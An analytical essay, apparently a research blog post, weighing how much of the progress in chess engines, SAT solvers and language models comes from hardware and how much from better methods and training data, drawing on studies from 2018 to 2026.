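Better hardware and programs have had surprisingly modest effects on chess ratings. In a post updated in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten pointed out that the ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the programs' efficiency grew exponentially. If designing intelligent machines is like playing chess, Felten argued, a machine that improves its own design won't set off an intelligence explosion, because large increases in computing power and efficiency will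 produce only small increases in intelligence.

Hippke's measurements agree with Felten on this. The 2020 post states that Elo grows with the square of computing power, but its own plot shows Elo growing roughly with the logarithm, so that each doubling of computing adds about the same number of points. If the rating really grew with the square, a computer half as fast would have a quarter of the rating. The 2021 follow-up measured the loss directly:

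| Positions per move | Rating | Average points lost per halving since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 24 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 76 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 179 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 268 |

On fast computers, ratings grow even more slowly than the logarithm of computing power, since further doublings add fewer and fewer points. The figures for individual halvings are noisy, and another program, Houdini 3, kept gaining 70 points per doubling up to about four million positions per move. But none of the data show ratings growing as fast as computing power.

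Felten's straight line of Elo ratings does not necessarily mean that progress was slow, because the Elo scale is defined by the chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again, so a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially.

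The right scale depends on its use. The odds of winning matter to someone who wants to win a match, while someone who wants advice on a move cares how much worse it is than the best move, and that gap can't shrink below zero. Two programs that both play almost perfectly will mostly draw, so extra hardware can't give either one a large lead. Some of the flattening in the table may therefore come from chess itself. A harder task might leave more room for improvement or reach its limits much sooner, and we can't tell which from chess ratings.

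### Old and new solvers on old and new computers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) ran both halves of the comparison on real machines. A SAT problem asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. For example, "A or B, and not A" is true if A is false and B is true. With hundreds of variables, there are far too many combinations to try them all. Solvers in the early 1990s set some of the variables, and went back to try other values when they met a contradiction. Later solvers also find which settings caused the contradiction, and add a rule to avoid that combination in the rest of the search.

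The old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one had a Xeon processor from 2019. Fichte and colleagues also had a Pentium II from 1998, but its cache could serve only 512 megabytes of memory, and they wanted at least a gigabyte for a modern operating system and modern solvers. They chose 200 formulas, three solvers from 1996 to 2003, and three from 2016 to 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per formula. On average, they solved:

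| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new computer. But both combinations solved 124 formulas if we count every formula that at least one of the three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that software mattered at least as much as hardware.

The bottom right corner of the table seems more important to me. New software alone adds 41 formulas to the original 53, and new hardware alone adds 27, for a combined 68. Changing both adds 138. About half of that improvement appears only when both have changed, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

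Individual solvers differed greatly in how much they gained from the new computer, enough to change their ranking. Grasp, from 1996, went from solving 73 formulas to 76, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved the most formulas on the new computer, 195, but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers tuned it for modern hardware.

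Researchers had often used these 200 formulas to tune solvers, which may favour the newer solvers. The experiment also left out solvers that use many processors at once and formulas too large for the old computer, so it misses much of what new hardware makes possible. The number of formulas solved is no more natural a scale than an Elo rating.

### What better training methods saved

Researchers usually measure an improvement in language model methods by how much computation it saves. If an old method needs 10^18 FLOP to train a model of a certain quality and a new method needs 10^17, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from hundreds of published models, that training methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. By comparison, Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would give a gain of 32 in a decade.

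Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which improvements were responsible for that progress. They trained a small transformer with modern methods, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements, including the switch to transformers from an earlier kind of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the effects of some improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, such as better data, the total reduction was a factor of about 76.

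Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the savings from better algorithms grow with the amount of computation. They trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTM is an earlier kind of network that reads one token after another and carries a summary of what it has read. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the two curves gives a factor of 77 at the amounts of computation people used in 2017, and 352 at those of 2023. An algorithmic improvement whose benefit grows with the amount of computation is called a scale-dependent gain.

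Another scale-dependent gain came from better choices of model size. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra computation into a larger model. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and the data should grow at the same rate. The two approaches work about equally well for the small models that Kaplan's group tested, but Hoffmann's works better for larger ones. By 2023 the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain.

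All the other improvements together saved a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. Because savings multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. By this measure, the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88 per cent of the total.

At 10^16 FLOP, all the progress in methods since 2012 may be worth only about a factor of 20, less than hardware gained in a decade. The reference Pentium II, at its maximum speed, would need eleven months to do that much computation and over a million years to reach the 2023 scale of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the new training methods would have helped its owner only modestly.

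The 88 per cent figure depends on a very large extrapolation, from models with tens of millions of parameters to a scale at which nobody trains LSTMs. A small change in the slope of the LSTM curve changes the result a lot, and an earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. Gundlach and colleagues found that the scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the total gain when they changed the difference between the slopes by 25 per cent. I find the general pattern convincing, but not the exact share.

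Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided improvements into those that help at any scale and those that mainly help at large scales. They trained small GPT-style models of two sizes. The improvements they expected to help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5. Those they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. This fits the theory, but the experiment did not reach a scale at which any of the second group produced a gain.

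Sanderson and colleagues assessed the transformer using results from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a small transformer did as well with 3.3 × 10^18, about a twentieth as much. A similar comparison for a larger transformer showed a roughly 50-fold reduction in training compute.

Sanderson and colleagues disagree with Gundlach and colleagues about mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks but use only a few for each token. Gundlach and colleagues count this design as a factor of two at every scale. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a factor of seven, mostly at very large scale, because small models gain little from specialised subnetworks and still have to choose between them. If that is right, even more of the progress in methods depends on having a lot of hardware.

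### Better data

Neither group tested better training data, which may be the largest improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on many combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, the newest data were worth a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe a factor of 3.7. The new data helped an old recipe about as much as a new one.

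The 2019 collection contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection contains text that a trained classifier picked from a scrape of the whole web as likely to improve a model's performance. Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text. A model trained on carefully chosen text isn't necessarily better at predicting ordinary web pages.

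This difference matters because developers choose data with the tests in mind. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with the newer Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but the tests don't include them. Some of the measured progress is therefore improvement specifically in the skills being tested, although people also want models to be good at mathematics and code.

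Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on the models was unimportant. Large training runs tend to fail because the adjustments to the parameters can grow out of control or the chips can run out of memory, and much of the research on models went into preventing this. An improvement that lets a developer use 100,000 chips without the run failing saves no computation in a small experiment, but the extra hardware would be useless without it. Patel and Han also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

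Good data can also take computation to produce. Developers have to train and run the classifier that selects the text, and they may use a large model to write training text for a small one. There is no agreed rule for whether to include the large model's computation in the total for the small model.

### Why nobody can divide the credit exactly

If improvements in methods saved the same factor at every scale, the order in which people adopted them wouldn't affect their share of the credit. With scale-dependent gains it does. Suppose a developer in 2012 has an LSTM and 10^16 FLOP, and a developer in 2023 has modern methods and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Using the figures from Gundlach and colleagues, the 2023 model is as good as an LSTM trained with about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, an improvement of 4.4 billion times. There are two ways to get there:

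| Order of changes | Factor from methods | Factor from computation | Share for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods first | 20 | 220 million | 13% |
| Computation first | 3,360 | 1.3 million | 37% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, and both rows describe the same progress. People changed methods and hardware together, so neither order is the right one. Averaging the two rows would be a convention and would not show what caused the improvement.

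The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more computation than the last but otherwise the same. The efficiency of their methods seems to rise by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer. Since the methods don't change during the series, the apparent progress in them comes from growth in computation.

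Hardware also affects which methods researchers develop. An LSTM has to process the tokens of a text in order, while a transformer can process all of them at once during training. Sanderson and colleagues regard this as the transformer's main advantage. Parallel processing helps a great deal on a GPU with thousands of units, but hardly at all on a Pentium II, which would have to process the tokens one after another anyway.

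### The best models and the cheapest ones

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes test scores and training computation for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test, MMLU-Pro, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The paper fits an equation that relates each score to training computation, release period and developer, plus a remainder that these factors don't explain. Ten times as much computation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, after a correction for guessing.

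They then applied the equation to the highest-scoring models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The share of performance they attribute to computation rose from 77 to 88 per cent. Corrected for guessing, the top score rose from 30 to 85 per cent. Training computation grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared by all developers improved only 7.5-fold.

Better methods made more difference to smaller models. In early 2023 the smallest model from a major developer to score 15 per cent had used 10^23.1 FLOP. A later model scored slightly higher with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. Shared methods and company-specific techniques contributed about equally to this reduction. If smaller developers are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold. So in this period better methods mostly reduced the computation needed for a good model, while the best models came mostly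 from more computation.

The equation gives methods the same value at every scale. If a method helps large models more than small ones, the equation will tend to count the extra benefit as an effect of computation. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the effect of computation changed over time and found no significant difference, but they had only two and a half years of data, all from long after developers had switched to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also report a figure of 88 per cent, but the match is a coincidence, because theirs is a share of the gains from methods alone.

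The figure for GPT-4.5 is also doubtful. OpenAI hasn't published its training computation, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that would take an H100 GPU 1.1 billion hours. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 slightly below that of Grok 4, which was about $500 million. Even if every GPU ran at full speed throughout, that would be less than 50 cents per GPU-hour, which is implausibly cheap.

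If the true figure were a tenth as large and the rest of the equation stayed the same, computation would account for a rise of 2.1 in the logarithm of the odds instead of 2.9, out of a total rise of 2.5. It would still be the largest contribution. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the models that relied on such estimates, and computation remained the main reason for progress at the top.

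A different approach divides progress more evenly between hardware and better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single capability score for 179 models. The score resembles an Elo rating, with tests in place of opponents. How well a model does on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. As in chess, capability rises roughly in a straight line when computation grows exponentially. The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would have produced about 0.3 points of this with no increase in training computation.

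That is slightly more than half of the progress, but the range runs from 0.1 to 0.5, or from about a fifth to nine tenths. Separating methods from computation requires knowing how much computation alone improves a model. Ho and colleagues estimated this from only three families of four Llama models each, and one family gave a much lower answer than the others. They also didn't have enough data to test whether methods help equally at every scale, so they assumed that they do.

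### GPT-5, a better model from less training

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. This excludes the most obvious counterexample to the idea that the best models need the most training computation. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was clearly better than GPT-4.5, though according to Epoch AI it probably used less training computation. Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 capability scores of 2.65 and 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress.

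Each earlier GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer. In the same article, Josh You of Epoch AI says OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from its competitor Anthropic.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI divided its computation differently between two stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then train it further on particular tasks in a stage called post-training. Until 2024, the first stage typically used a hundred times as much computation as the second. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training much more effective. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on the first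 stage and $2 million on the second could cut the first to $20 million and get the same performance. This tenfold reduction is a rough estimate and varies from one test to another.

GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that a better method can outweigh a smaller final training run, but not that OpenAI could have made the same progress without more hardware. Epoch AI counts only the final run. It thinks OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went into experiments rather than training the final models or running them for customers.

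Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer, because they can write thousands of tokens before replying. Comparisons of training computation alone leave this out, so part of what looks like an improvement in training methods comes from using more hardware to answer each question.

The saving may also be temporary. Developers could increase post-training many times over with little extra computation because it started out so small. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that post-training was growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon use as much computation as the first stage. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training computation than GPT-4.5.

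OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but there appears to be no public estimate of how much computation went into training the leading closed models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can check this prediction. Spending is easier to follow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that money also pays for experiments and for answering customers' queries, and we can't tell from the total how much went into any one model. The gains of the 2026 models can't yet be divided between computation and methods, even roughly.
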